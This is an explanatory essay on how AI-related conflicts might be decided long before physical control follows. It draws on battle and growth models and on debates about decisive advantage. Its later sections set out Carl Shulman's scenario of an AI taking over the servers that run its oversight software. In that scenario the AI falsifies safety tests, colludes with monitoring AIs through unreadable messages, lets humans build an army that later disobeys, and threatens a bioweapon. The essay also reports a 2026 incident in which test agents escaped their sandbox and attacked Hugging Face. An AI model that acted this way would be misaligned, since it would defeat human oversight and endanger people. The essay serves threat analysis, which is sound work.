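# Fast decision and slow execution in AI conflict

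## What it means for a conflict to be decided before it is over

In many conflicts, one side reaches a position from which it will win, then spends months or years turning that position into control by building weapons, moving armies and occupying ground. This delay could matter a great deal in a conflict involving advanced artificial intelligence (AI), whether the rivals are states, companies or the AI systems themselves. Software can copy itself, break into computers and move money much faster than factories, robots and armies can operate. A side might therefore gain a winning lead in computers, money or position long before any machine has physically enforced the result. Meanwhile, the losers might still be running the power stations and ports on which the winner depends.

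The Second World War is a familiar example that did not involve AI. When Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, concluded that his side had won. He admitted in his memoirs that nobody could tell how long the war would last or how it would end, but he called the rest "merely the proper application of overwhelming force" (reproduced in International Churchill Society, 2021). Charles de Gaulle, the leader of the Free French, took the same view. The magazine Policy Options quotes him as saying, "The war is over. Of course there are years of fighting ahead". Japan surrendered in September 1945, three years and nine months after the attack.

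Much of the overwhelming force had to be built in shipyards, and the Americans had started early. Almost seventeen months before Pearl Harbor, Congress raised the authorised size of the US Navy by 1,325,000 tons. The law assigned 385,000 tons of that to capital ships, the largest warships, and 200,000 tons to aircraft carriers (Naval History and Heritage Command, *Naval Expansion Act, 19 July 1940*, 1940). Congress could authorise the fleet with a vote, but building it took years, as did expanding the shipyards. According to the US Navy's own wartime account, in GG Archives' *The Wartime Navy*, the expansion of the yards began in September 1939 and kept accelerating until early 1943.

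The **decision date** is the moment after which the losing side can no longer do anything to change who wins. **Execution** is the physical work of building, moving, seizing and producing that turns a decided result into actual control. The **interval** is the time between the decision date and the end of execution. If Churchill was right that the Second World War was decided on 7 December 1941, the interval lasted nearly four years.

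### The point of no return

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, applied this way of thinking to AI in *The date of AI Takeover*. He argued that people planning careers around reducing the danger from AI should focus on the **point of no return**, the date after which people who want to prevent an outcome have lost most of their ability to do so. They had been asking how many years remained before an AI takeover, reasoning that a plan that produces results after that date is worthless. Kokotajlo accepted the reasoning but thought they were using the wrong date, because an AI that holds firm political control, orders people about and monopolises violence has reached the end of the process. The point of no return might come years before the usual milestones, such as a doubling of world output in four years or the release of a superhuman artificial general intelligence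 (AGI), an AI that outperforms people across the whole range of intellectual work.

In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a superhuman AI agent is still inside a sealed test environment. Nobody knows how to align it, that is, to give it the goals its makers want, and other developers will soon finish and release their own version. There is too little time to convince them of the risk, and only another unaligned AI could oppose theirs. Conquering the world might then take years, but he considers the outcome already decided. Another example involves no superhuman system. Weak, narrow AIs spread through the economy, their capabilities improve much faster than safety techniques, and they earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In the last example, the only powerful AI is a set of persuasion tools, which have made public debate so tribal that no government can attend to AI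 risk, or have broken up the community that worried about it.

Only the sealed-agent case resembles a conflict with a winner. In the other two, no AI has beaten anybody, but one group has lost its political capacity. This is a reason to distinguish the point of no return from the decision date. Kokotajlo defines the point of no return for a particular "we", the people trying to reduce AI risk, who could lose their influence while a government that never listened to them could still switch off the machines. For anyone on the losing side, the point of no return may fall well before the decision date, but it cannot fall after it.

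The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar point about existential risks, the threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He compared them to climate change, whose effects arrive so late that the world could pass a point of no return long before the damage shows. He advised people to focus more on when they can still act than on when the event itself happens. Climate change is a good parallel for the delay in an AI takeover but a weaker one for its execution. Warming needs no workers, while a takeover that relies on mines, factories and power lines would need them for at least a while, and some of them may belong to the losing side.

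In a long argument about the essay on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk, one critic objected that a point of no return makes sense only relative to a class of interventions. The critic gave the example of a falling ball. Suppose the ball weighs one kilogram and can be stopped only by a net that absorbs up to 20 kilogram-metres per second of momentum. The ball gains about 9.8 of those units every second, so the last chance to stop it comes about two seconds into the fall. With a net twice as strong, the last chance comes at about four seconds, even though the ball falls in the same way. The critic said it would be odd to treat the last chance as a fact about the ball and then use it to work out how strong a net to buy.

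The same critic thought that people lose influence over AI gradually, so no future historian could date the loss to a single moment. In the critic's view, people lost a little in 1960, when Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, did not drop everything to work on the problem, and a little more when OpenAI was founded. Kokotajlo had partly conceded this in his essay, which allowed that control might slip away over several years and might already have begun to. In the discussion he added that he measures the loss against the influence a group has today, so the point of no return is when most of that influence is gone.

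More recent writing also allows for gradual loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) surveys what people mean by "loss of control" and includes the work of Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who describe a civilisation that loses control through many incremental disruptions. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) contrasts an overt, quick takeover with an accumulative loss, in which threats and vulnerabilities build up until a trigger point, when control is lost. Even the accumulative loss therefore happens at a particular moment, though that moment depends on everything that came before.

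On the logic of the net, the critic is plainly right, so the search for a single decision date should be abandoned. But an outcome can still be prevented only before it happens, often long before, so a plan that counts down to the day AI rules is still a bad plan. It also makes sense to ask when a particular move, such as cutting the electricity to a set of data centres, stops working. Each move has its own last day, and the decision date is the day on which the last effective move, or combination of moves, permanently stops working.

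Much depends here on what counts as an open move. It has to be one that people could find and carry out with the knowledge and means they have. If every move possible in principle counted, there would never be a decision date, since somebody could always sit down and type out the code of a perfectly safe superintelligence. It is harder to say whether a move is open when people have the means to make it but lack the political will. In a LessWrong discussion of AI timelines and points of no return, participants considered a "soft" point, at which people could in theory turn AI systems off but too little geopolitical will remains to do it. One participant answered that will can fluctuate, so it may be absent this year and return the next. That seems correct, and it means that a move governments refuse to make is still open, though they may go on refusing until it no longer works.

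### Three meanings of "decided"

People who call a conflict decided may mean any of three things. In the strict sense, no move still available to the loser can change the result. In a looser sense, one side is very likely to win. Sometimes people mean only that the parties believe the outcome is settled and act accordingly.

The strict sense of "decided" is demanding. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a similar standard for the permanent disempowerment of people who survive. They must have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. Depending on AI, delegating to it for a time, or temporarily losing control does not meet this standard.

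Whether the Second World War was decided in December 1941 depends on which of the three senses is meant. Churchill and de Gaulle believed that the war was won, while the governments in Tokyo and Berlin did not. Japan's victories over the following weeks seemed to belie Churchill's confidence, and on 10 December Japanese aircraft sank the battleship *Prince of Wales* and the battle cruiser *Repulse* (International Churchill Society, 2024). Judged by shipbuilding and steel production, the odds still heavily favoured the Allies. It is much less clear whether the result was closed in the strict sense on 7 December, because Germany was not yet at war with the United States. Hitler declared war four days later, but he could have held back. Nobody can now establish whether that would have saved him, but anyone who claims that the war was strictly decided on the 7th has to show that it would not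 have. We also know of Churchill's certainty through memoirs he wrote when he already knew the outcome.

A side that is very likely to lose can still have something to bargain with while the conflict continues. Suppose an AI system has seized most of the world's data centres, but humans still hold the electricity grid. If they cut the power, they have a one in twenty chance of defeating the AI, and even a failed attempt destroys a tenth of what the AI stands to gain. If the whole prize is worth 100, fighting is worth 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 to the AI, which does better under any settlement that leaves it more than that. The humans can therefore ask for up to 14.5.

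Take away the one chance in twenty and keep the damage. The conflict is now decided in the strict sense, and fighting is worth 90 to the AI. Humans might still obtain up to 10 in better terms, since the AI would like to avoid the damage, but nothing they do will change who wins. This is what the strict sense rules out by definition: leverage over the result. Lopsided odds do not rule it out. Nor does belief, although belief can waste it. Humans who wrongly think the power cut is hopeless will ask for nothing, and the 14.5 goes to the AI. (The sums also assume that the AI keeps to the settlement, a promise that a side growing stronger every month has trouble making credible.)

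### Advantage, speed and leverage

Much of the literature on AI and power uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term **decisive strategic advantage**, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to permit complete world domination. The term describes what a side could do, which it may not yet have done. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives one use for such a lead, forcibly stopping every other AI programme. It also quotes Bostrom's definition of a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. In the sequence described here, a decisive strategic advantage comes near the start and a singleton near the end.

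Researchers disagree about how large the lead must be. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which would upend the nuclear balance and leave rivals at that state's mercy. Only a strategic monopoly fits Bostrom's definition. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) arrives at a similar requirement. Because advantage is relative, a superintelligence would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation before it gave anyone a decisive military advantage. A rival whose missiles would survive an attack may face terrible odds and still be able to use them to deny the stronger side its victory.

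*Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that the first developer to reach a given level of capability would automatically dominate those one level below. The advantage may depend on being far enough ahead, and well-resourced thieves could keep closing the gap by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) leaves open what a decisive advantage would consist of, and asks whether propaganda and persuasion might provide one without weapons. Bostrom's definition is clear enough, but outsiders have no agreed test for whether a rival has met it, so a conflict could be decided without the losers noticing.

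**Machine speed** makes a conflict more likely to be decided before it is over. It means acting at the pace at which computers run, without waiting for people to read, discuss and approve each step. The part of a conflict that runs this way is its fast phase, and people can lose options during it because they don't act in time. If a government needs a month to agree on shutting down a data centre and the fast phase lasts a day, the shutdown comes too late. Carl Shulman's account of an AI takeover, in which humans lose control of the computers first, relies on such a phase. Machine speed does much less to accelerate physical construction, so robots and factories take far longer to multiply than copies of a program.

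**Leverage** is the ability to change what the stronger side does, by withholding what it needs or by imposing costs on it. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) identifies the same two sources of human leverage, the AI's dependence on what humans supply and the cost humans can impose if bargaining fails. His model treats speed of action separately, as part of a side's bargaining power, along with patience and the ability to commit. He proves that, for an AI that cares nothing for humans, bargaining power does not affect whether some division of resources would leave both sides better off than they would be without each other. Where humans can impose no costs, the existence of such a division depends on how much of its output the AI could produce without them and how large a share they need to stay as well off as before. Bargaining power does affect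 which division the two sides settle on. In Mohseni's illustration of rising AI capability, humans fall below their pre-AI standard of living while the AI still needs them. The illustration uses chosen numbers and is not a forecast, but it suggests that an AI could need humans without their being able to get good terms from it.

None of this establishes that a slow physical phase is an interval in the strict sense. If humans still have even one move that would change the result when the fast phase ends, the conflict is not yet decided, whatever the odds and whatever the parties believe. If they have none, the years of construction that follow are only execution. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which human moves stay open after the fast phase, and for how long.

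## Models in which the result is fixed at the start

Nobody can calculate the decision date of a real conflict exactly, because nobody can list every move that remains open. The date can be calculated exactly in a mathematical model, whose author chooses which moves exist. In some models of battle and economic growth, one side is bound to win from certain starting positions, however long it takes. Numerical examples show how quickly a losing position becomes harder to reverse and which moves the models leave out.

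### A battle between unequal forces

During the First World War the English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out what happens in a battle when every unit can fire at the enemy. Each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemy units still fighting. Suppose 1,000 units face 800 of equal quality, and each unit destroys 0.05 enemy units a day. At first the larger side loses 40 units a day and the smaller side loses 50. Because the smaller side is shrinking faster, the larger side's daily losses fall faster than the smaller side's.

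If A is the size of the larger force and B the size of the smaller one, A shrinks by 0.05B a day and B shrinks by 0.05A. This keeps A² − B² constant, which is why people call it the square law. Here the difference is 1,000² − 800² = 360,000. When B reaches zero, A² equals 360,000, so the larger side wins with 600 units left. The fight takes about 22 days, but anyone who knows the starting numbers can calculate the result on day 0.

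To reverse the result, the smaller side has to raise its fighting strength above the larger side's. It could do this with extra units or better ones, since in Lanchester's equations a side's fighting strength is the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number.

| Day | Larger side | Smaller side | Extra units needed to draw level | Or: quality needed, relative to the enemy's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
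| 0 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 1.6 times |
| 10 | 711 | 381 | 330 | 3.5 times |
| 20 | 603 | 59 | 544 | 104 times |

The shortfall grows by about 5 percent a day. On day 0, reinforcements equal to a quarter of the smaller force would close it. By day 20, the smaller side would need nine times as many new units as it has left.

The battle is decided on day 0 only if no reinforcements can arrive. Suppose the smaller side has 400 units on the way. It wins if they arrive before its shortfall passes 400, which happens shortly before day 14, and loses if they arrive later. The decision date is then about day 14, and the interval lasts the remaining eight days. The smaller side might also win by catching the larger force in two separate halves of 500. It would beat the first half with about 624 units left and the second with about 374.

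### A race between growing economies

Armies in Lanchester's battle can only shrink, whereas factories can build more factories. A side that starts far behind can therefore win if it has a short enough **doubling time**, the time a growing stock, such as robots or factories, takes to double. Suppose one side has a tenth of its rival's industry but doubles it every 6 months, while the rival takes 24 months. The smaller side doubles twice a year and the rival completes half a doubling, so the smaller side gains one and a half doublings a year. It must gain about 3.3 doublings to close a tenfold gap, which takes about 2.2 years. A year later, its industry is 2.8 times as large as its rival's.

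Speed counts for more than size here. Starting with a hundredth of the rival's industry instead of a tenth, the smaller side would still draw level in about 4.4 years. If it needed 12 months to double instead of 6, the original tenfold deficit would take about 6.6 years to close. (How fast robots really multiply is an empirical question, for a later section.)

The larger side can avoid being overtaken by learning to build as fast as its rival. If it does so after one year, both sides then grow at the same rate, and the rival stays at 28 percent of the larger side's size. If it takes three years, the rival is already 2.3 times as large and keeps that lead. A larger side that needs a year to copy the method and convert its factories has to start within about 14 months. At that point it still has almost three times as much industry as its rival, so it could be about to lose the race while published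 statistics show it far ahead.

### Could one country outgrow the world?

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applied this reasoning to whole countries. He asked whether the country leading in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone, without attacking anybody. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, one that starts eight times as large as the other stays eight times as large.

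Davidson thinks AGI could break this pattern. A country could use its output to build AI systems and robots, whose labour would produce still more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger, so bigger economies would grow faster than smaller ones. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

He illustrates the idea with the formula Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets the strength of the feedback. If two economies with outputs of 60 and 40 follow this formula and do not trade, the smaller has reached only 60 by the time the larger has doubled to 120. When the larger reaches 240, the smaller is at 80. When the larger has grown a hundredfold, the smaller has not quite tripled, and the larger one's share of their joint output has risen from 60 to 98 percent. The formula eventually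 gives infinite output, so it can describe only part of any real history. Within that part, the economy that starts out larger always pulls further ahead.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output, but the rest of the world would outgrow it if other countries traded with one another and not with it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing the rest. Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share if it leads on AI. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

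No country makes everything it needs, however. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print advanced chips. Davidson accepts that a sudden break would be expensive but argues that the losses could be brief. If breaking off trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. When economies double every year or faster, a leader might soon recover. The leader could also threaten to stop trading to get a deal that preserved its lead, or it could withdraw gradually.

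Copying worries him much more, because imitating a technology is easier than inventing it. This helps explain why Japan and China grew so fast while they were catching up. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance rose with computing power, by itself made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also take apart any robot or chip they buy.

The leader's own companies would spread the technology as well. AI would give the United States an abundance of cognitive labour, but most of the world's factories and manual workers are elsewhere. American companies would compete to sell their AI to foreign manufacturers, for example in Germany. Workers there would follow the AI's instructions to build robots, and each generation of robots would build the next in the same factories. Washington could ban the sales, but that would sacrifice a lot of revenue,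 and Chinese companies might take the customers.

Another worry is the precedent a bloc would set. If 51 of 100 equal players can form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Davidson finds this less of an obstacle, because a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away. He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He can imagine that effort coming from an American-led bloc acting against authoritarian states, or from a small group that had seized power in a coup.

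Even a large economic lead might be temporary, because others could catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. Davidson thinks the leader could prevent this by claiming the solar system's resources while it was ahead, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

The Forethought analysis deliberately leaves out military action, which limits what "outgrow" can mean. The American economy is already many times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot dictate terms to a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

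Davidson also asked whether a single company could outgrow everyone else. It would need a monopoly on the most advanced AI and would have to acquire more physical capital than the rest of the world before losing that monopoly. He puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled its capital every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. If its capital doubled once a year, his estimate for the period immediately after AGI, it would have less than $2 trillion after nine months and would need more than eight years to reach $400 trillion. He considered success unlikely but not absurd. In a later note he called it more plausible than he first thought, because the relevant moment comes after AI systems have finished rapidly improving their own software, when they would be much more capable than the first AGI.

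### Whether a short lead is enough

Kokotajlo replied that a lead of a few months could be enough, and that Davidson's argument relied too much on copying. Leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If one country's technology were advancing at 100 times the normal rate, engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to work out how a new product was made, and by then it would be obsolete. He also expected spying to become harder, because once AI systems did the research, no human employee would hold the important secrets and no human spy could be hired as a researcher.

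On this view, a six-month lead is equivalent to a fifty-year lead at today's pace of progress. Kokotajlo asked what the Israeli army could do to the American army of fifty years earlier. He thought even a country the size of Israel might outgrow the rest of the world if it had superintelligence six months before anyone else and nobody attacked or blockaded it. It would use the income from its software and inventions to buy minerals and machinery, then use the machinery to build better machinery.

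Davidson objected that copying would speed up as well, since the followers would also have AI, and an existing product gives more clues than starting from scratch. Kokotajlo was imagining superintelligence competing against people, whereas Davidson had assumed that both sides had AI. Davidson conceded that during a very fast software explosion, six months could be a huge gap, roughly equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more intelligently. In that case, German engineers using Chinese AI six months behind might be too slow.

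The remaining disagreement was about factories. Davidson expected software progress to run out eventually, after which the followers would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If physical production then took many more years to multiply, they would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expected the software explosion to overlap with the **industrial explosion**, in which automated factories build more automated factories and physical production accelerates. The leader would then have more than half of the world's useful capital before anyone matched its AI. Davidson agreed that this would be decisive, but he doubted that factories and robots would be doubling in less than three months so soon. In his argument, slow factory growth gives the losing side time to obtain the winner's main advantage. If the losing side cannot obtain it, slow growth only delays the same result.

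Kokotajlo made an earlier version of his argument in 2019. He supposed that AI development would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast, so a lead of between four months and three years would equal about 30 years of industrial progress. He argued that several times in the past three centuries, the strongest state could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. A project could build up such a lead by hoarding its own discoveries while using everyone else's public ones. Critics answered that a project that refuses to sell its discoveries earns less than its rivals and has less to invest. One critic also pointed out that an AI project spending a billion dollars a year is about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy. It would need about seventeen doublings to match the world, so an argument about the last few doublings leaves out most of the growth required.

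Kokotajlo later wrote, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), that one of his key arguments was "importantly flawed". He had come to think that the more widely AI progress is spread among projects, the less likely any of them is to gain such an advantage. His later reply to Davidson avoids part of this difficulty by assuming that one country has superintelligence while no one else does. This makes the lead much more valuable, but such a lead would be unlikely with many competing projects.

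### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

Both sides of that exchange depend on whether the leader's growth outpaces the follower's copying. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American policy research organisation RAND, models this contest mathematically. A **decisive economic advantage** is a lead that the economy's own feedback widens until the follower cannot catch up. It can develop without a decisive strategic advantage, and it does not by itself give the leader the power to coerce others.

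The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and describes the gaps between them. The technology gap, x, measures how much more productive the leader's labour is, whether human or AI. The deployment gap, z, measures how much more widely the leader uses AI. The hardware gap, h, is the gap in the computing infrastructure that runs AI. When investment is slow to respond to higher productivity, the model also includes a gap in ordinary capital. Together these gaps determine the income gap, y. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio between the two economies, so zero means equality and doubling a gap squares the ratio.

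The leader begins with an advantage in technology, deployment and hardware that lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. After that, the gaps change each year as follows:

- Change in x = λx·x + β·z
- Change in z = ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(z − h), where the last term applies only if z is greater than h
- Change in h = μ·y + λh·h

The three λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. A gap with a negative λ closes as the follower copies the leader and catches up, and a gap with a positive λ widens. β measures how much the leader learns from using AI widely, and ρ measures how strongly better technology encourages wider use. τ is the drag from a shortage of hardware, and μ is the rate at which extra income becomes extra hardware.

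When hardware is plentiful, leads die out only if λx + λz is below zero and λx × λz is greater than β × ρ. If either condition fails, the feedback widens even a small lead.

The sum fails when technology speeds up its own growth strongly enough, as it would if better AI did the research for still better AI. With λx = 0.3 and λz = −0.2, which add up to 0.1, and no other links, the technology gap doubles every 2.3 years on a log scale. A leader whose technology is 1.5 times as good as the follower's is 2.25 times as good after 2.3 years, about 5 times after 4.6 years and about 26 times after 7. RAND calls this an intelligence explosion.

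Both gaps can grow even when each would close by itself. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, λx and λz are both −0.2, so with no other influence each gap would halve in about three and a half years. But β and ρ are both 0.9, and their product, 0.81, is far above 0.04, the product of λx and λz. Wide use teaches the leader how to improve its AI, and better AI leads to wider use. If the leader starts 1.5 times ahead in both technology and deployment, each gap doubles in about a year for as long as hardware stays plentiful. If β and ρ were both 0.1, their product would be 0.01 and both leads would fade.

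Slow investment delays this process but does not stop it. In the version with slow capital, if the leader suddenly becomes more productive, 70 percent of the logarithmic productivity gap shows up in incomes at once, and the rest arrives as the leader builds more capital. If capital wears out at 10 percent a year, half of the remainder takes about ten years to arrive. When hardware is plentiful, capital does not affect the technology and deployment gaps, so they keep widening at the same speed however slowly the leader builds. Slow investment gives the follower more time before the income gap becomes large, but the follower still falls behind unless it uses that time to change one of the underlying tendencies.

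A shortage of hardware slows the leader down by limiting how much AI it can use. But the leader has more income to spend on hardware than the follower, so the shortage can come to protect its position. When hardware is scarce and capital adjusts quickly, leads grow if β × μ is greater than λx × (λh + μ). In the same illustrative case, μ is 0.1 and λh is −0.2, so the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02. The lead still grows, but the gap takes about four and a half years to double instead of one.

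Both sides face the physical bottleneck, but when the income gap is extreme, only the leader can realistically afford to remove it. If the leader's income is 100 times the follower's and it spends a tenth of that on hardware, it spends as much in one year as the follower's entire economy produces in ten.

### How often the leader runs away

Nobody knows the real values of β, ρ or most of the other numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing them at random from wide ranges and following each run for 20 years. Between 76 and 80 percent of runs diverged, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. That figure overstates how often the leader became dominant. In the diverging runs that stayed below a 100-fold income gap, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years. The share that did reach a 100-fold gap was much smaller:

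| Length of head start | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap, fast investment | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

Overall, 2,024 runs (about half) reached that point. A longer head start made extreme dominance more common but hardly changed how often runs diverged.

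The "about half" figure depends largely on the range chosen for λx, so it is not an estimate of probability. Of the 2,024 runs, 1,942 had a positive λx, meaning that advances in technology led to further advances. Another 80 came from the leader's reinvestment in hardware, and only 2 from the loop between technology and deployment. The model drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five runs in eight had a positive value from the start.

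The upper limit of 0.50 is a rough estimate. Sytsma started from recent software progress, equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, and supposed that automated research would make it four times as fast. He then assumed that half of the progress would matter for overall technology and that a quarter of the speed-up would last as a gap between the two economies. If rivals copied more of the speed-up than he assumed, there would be fewer runaway leaders. Among the roughly 1,500 runs in which better technology did not speed up further progress, only about one in twenty reached a 100-fold gap.

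### What the follower can do about it

In other simulations, the follower acts once the leader is five times as rich. Full-stack denial combines tight controls on advanced chips with restrictions on the leader's supply chains and infrastructure. Ecosystem containment tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through standards, procurement rules and limits on platform access. Among runs that would otherwise have reached a 100-fold gap, the table gives the share that did not reach it within 20 years.

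| Intervention at a five-fold gap | Strength | Technology feeds on itself | Technology does not feed on itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works poorly against an intelligence explosion because even the strong version lowers λx by only 0.06. If λx was 0.3, it falls to 0.24, and the technology gap continues to reinforce itself. In the runs that still reached a 100-fold gap, denial delayed it by about 1.3 years, compared with a delay of almost seven years when technology did not reinforce itself.

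Acting earlier helped most in the explosive runs. Strong denial prevented about a quarter of the extreme outcomes if it began while the gap was still small, but its success rate fell quickly when it began at larger gaps. Sytsma concludes that when a follower acts may matter more than how forcefully it acts. The slower runs support this conclusion less well. In them, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, and moving from weak to strong denial at a five-fold gap tripled the success rate. These percentages also come from only about eighty runs.

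Both interventions depend on conditions outside the model. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income has to be able to restrict the leader's access to chips, supply chains or markets. It can do this if it makes a component that the leader cannot replace. A follower with nothing the leader needs cannot choose strong denial, and for that follower the result could be decided well before the leader's income reaches five times its own. Like reinforcements in Lanchester's battle, the interventions can change the result only if they exist and can arrive in time.

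Several simplifications affect how far the model applies to a real conflict. The model has only two economies, so no third country can sell the follower what it lacks or join a coalition against the leader. Human and AI labour are perfect substitutes, although an appendix shows that relaxing this assumption does not necessarily prevent a decisive advantage. The tendencies also stay constant. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap could level off at a very large size instead of growing without limit.

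In Sytsma's model, neither economy can use violence, so a follower that sees the gap widening cannot attack the leader's factories while it still has a chance of success. Sytsma also assumes that AI works reliably and stays under its operators' control, so the leader always benefits from its growing stock of computers and robots. If the AI systems running that stock had aims of their own, the leading country might not win even after building up the winning position.

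## Losing control of the computers first

An AI system with aims of its own can turn a country's robots and factories against their owners only if people fail to correct it beforehand. Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, thinks this failure would happen inside computers, well before any fighting. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, he explained this by comparing a takeover to chess, in which a strong player first builds a better position and only later converts it into captures and checks.

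### Shulman's argument

Shulman reasons backwards from the end of a takeover. Developers train an AI by scoring what it does and adjusting it accordingly. If AI systems already hold territory or are piloting robots that shoot people, they must have done many things their developers would have penalised. People must therefore have lost the ability to correct the systems at some earlier point.

Developers' ability to control an AI depends on software. A program adjusts the AI's weights in response to human feedback, and other programs examine its internal workings or limit what it can do on the internet. If researchers ever build a reliable lie detector for AI, that will be software too. Much of this software runs on the same servers as the AI, and developers increasingly use AI to write it. An AI that gained control of those servers could change all of the checks at once.

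From then on, people can no longer rely on the results they see. Tests come back clean, and the AI appears safe and increasingly useful. Shulman calls this a Potemkin village, after the fake settlements supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Patel offered a precedent from 1984, when Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, used his Turing Award lecture to explain how the builder of a system could leave himself a hidden way in. An AI that designs most new software could plausibly do the same.

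People then do the physical work of supplying chips and electricity and building robots, since everything seems to be going well. Governments that distrust one another order automated factories and armies so as not to fall behind. The AI has a reason to stay hidden, because giant server farms are few and easy to identify. Eventually a government gives its largely automated army an order, and the army does not obey. Shulman thinks people might have built that army only months earlier.

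In this scenario humans, the losing side, willingly supply the labour that turns the AI's hidden advantage into control, because they think the factories and weapons are theirs.

The argument assumes that the AI systems cooperate. Many safety schemes use one AI to watch another, which fails if both would welcome a takeover. Shulman expects that capable systems could coordinate, since it is hard to stop them from exchanging messages that people cannot read. He adds that today's systems might not wait, because they may expect a later generation to replace them and every month brings some risk of discovery. But if they acted early, they would have fewer robots and face more people able to resist.

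### What the loss settles

If humans lose control of the computers, they can no longer take any action that depends on them, such as retraining the AI, restricting its access or shutting it down remotely. They can still act by other means, and Shulman grants that they could physically destroy the servers until the AI has infrastructure that works without humans or has gained control of human society. The outcome is therefore not strictly settled when humans lose control of the computers.

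But a move is open to people only if they could make it with the knowledge they have, and nobody bombs or unplugs a data centre that appears to be curing diseases. If people don't discover that they have lost the software before the AI can do without them, the day they lost it was the decision date after all. Otherwise, the loss was only a severe setback.

Slow factories help here even if people do nothing deliberate with the extra time. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each month that somebody notices. If the AI needs six months of human construction work, people have a 47 percent chance of finding out in time. If it needs two years, the chance is 92 percent. With a monthly chance of only 2 percent, the chances are 11 and 38 percent.

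This calculation overstates the chance that humans discover the deception, because it treats each month as an independent chance to do so. A deception that has fooled everybody for ten months is probably a good one and will probably last an eleventh. If there is an even chance that nobody can see through it, the chance of discovery never rises above one half, however long construction takes.

Discovery does not guarantee a response either. Shulman describes an AI that answers a threat to its servers by threatening to kill most of humanity with a biological weapon. A government might then refuse to act, even if it knew exactly what to do.

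### How late people noticed in 2026

The dates of two incidents in the summer of 2026 give some idea of how long discovery can take. In both, OpenAI was internally testing agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools. Neither incident was an attempted takeover, although in July the agents broke out of their test environment and gained access to other parts of OpenAI's research systems.

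In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Emily Forlini, 2026) gives the chronology from OpenAI's own investigation. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected its data. An internal alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July, its staff found evidence against their own agents on 20 July, and the company admitted responsibility on 21 July.

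By then Hugging Face had stopped the attack, two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal account in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that Hugging Face had already ended the activity when the two companies' teams connected. OpenAI later deactivated the unreleased model involved and restricted access to it.

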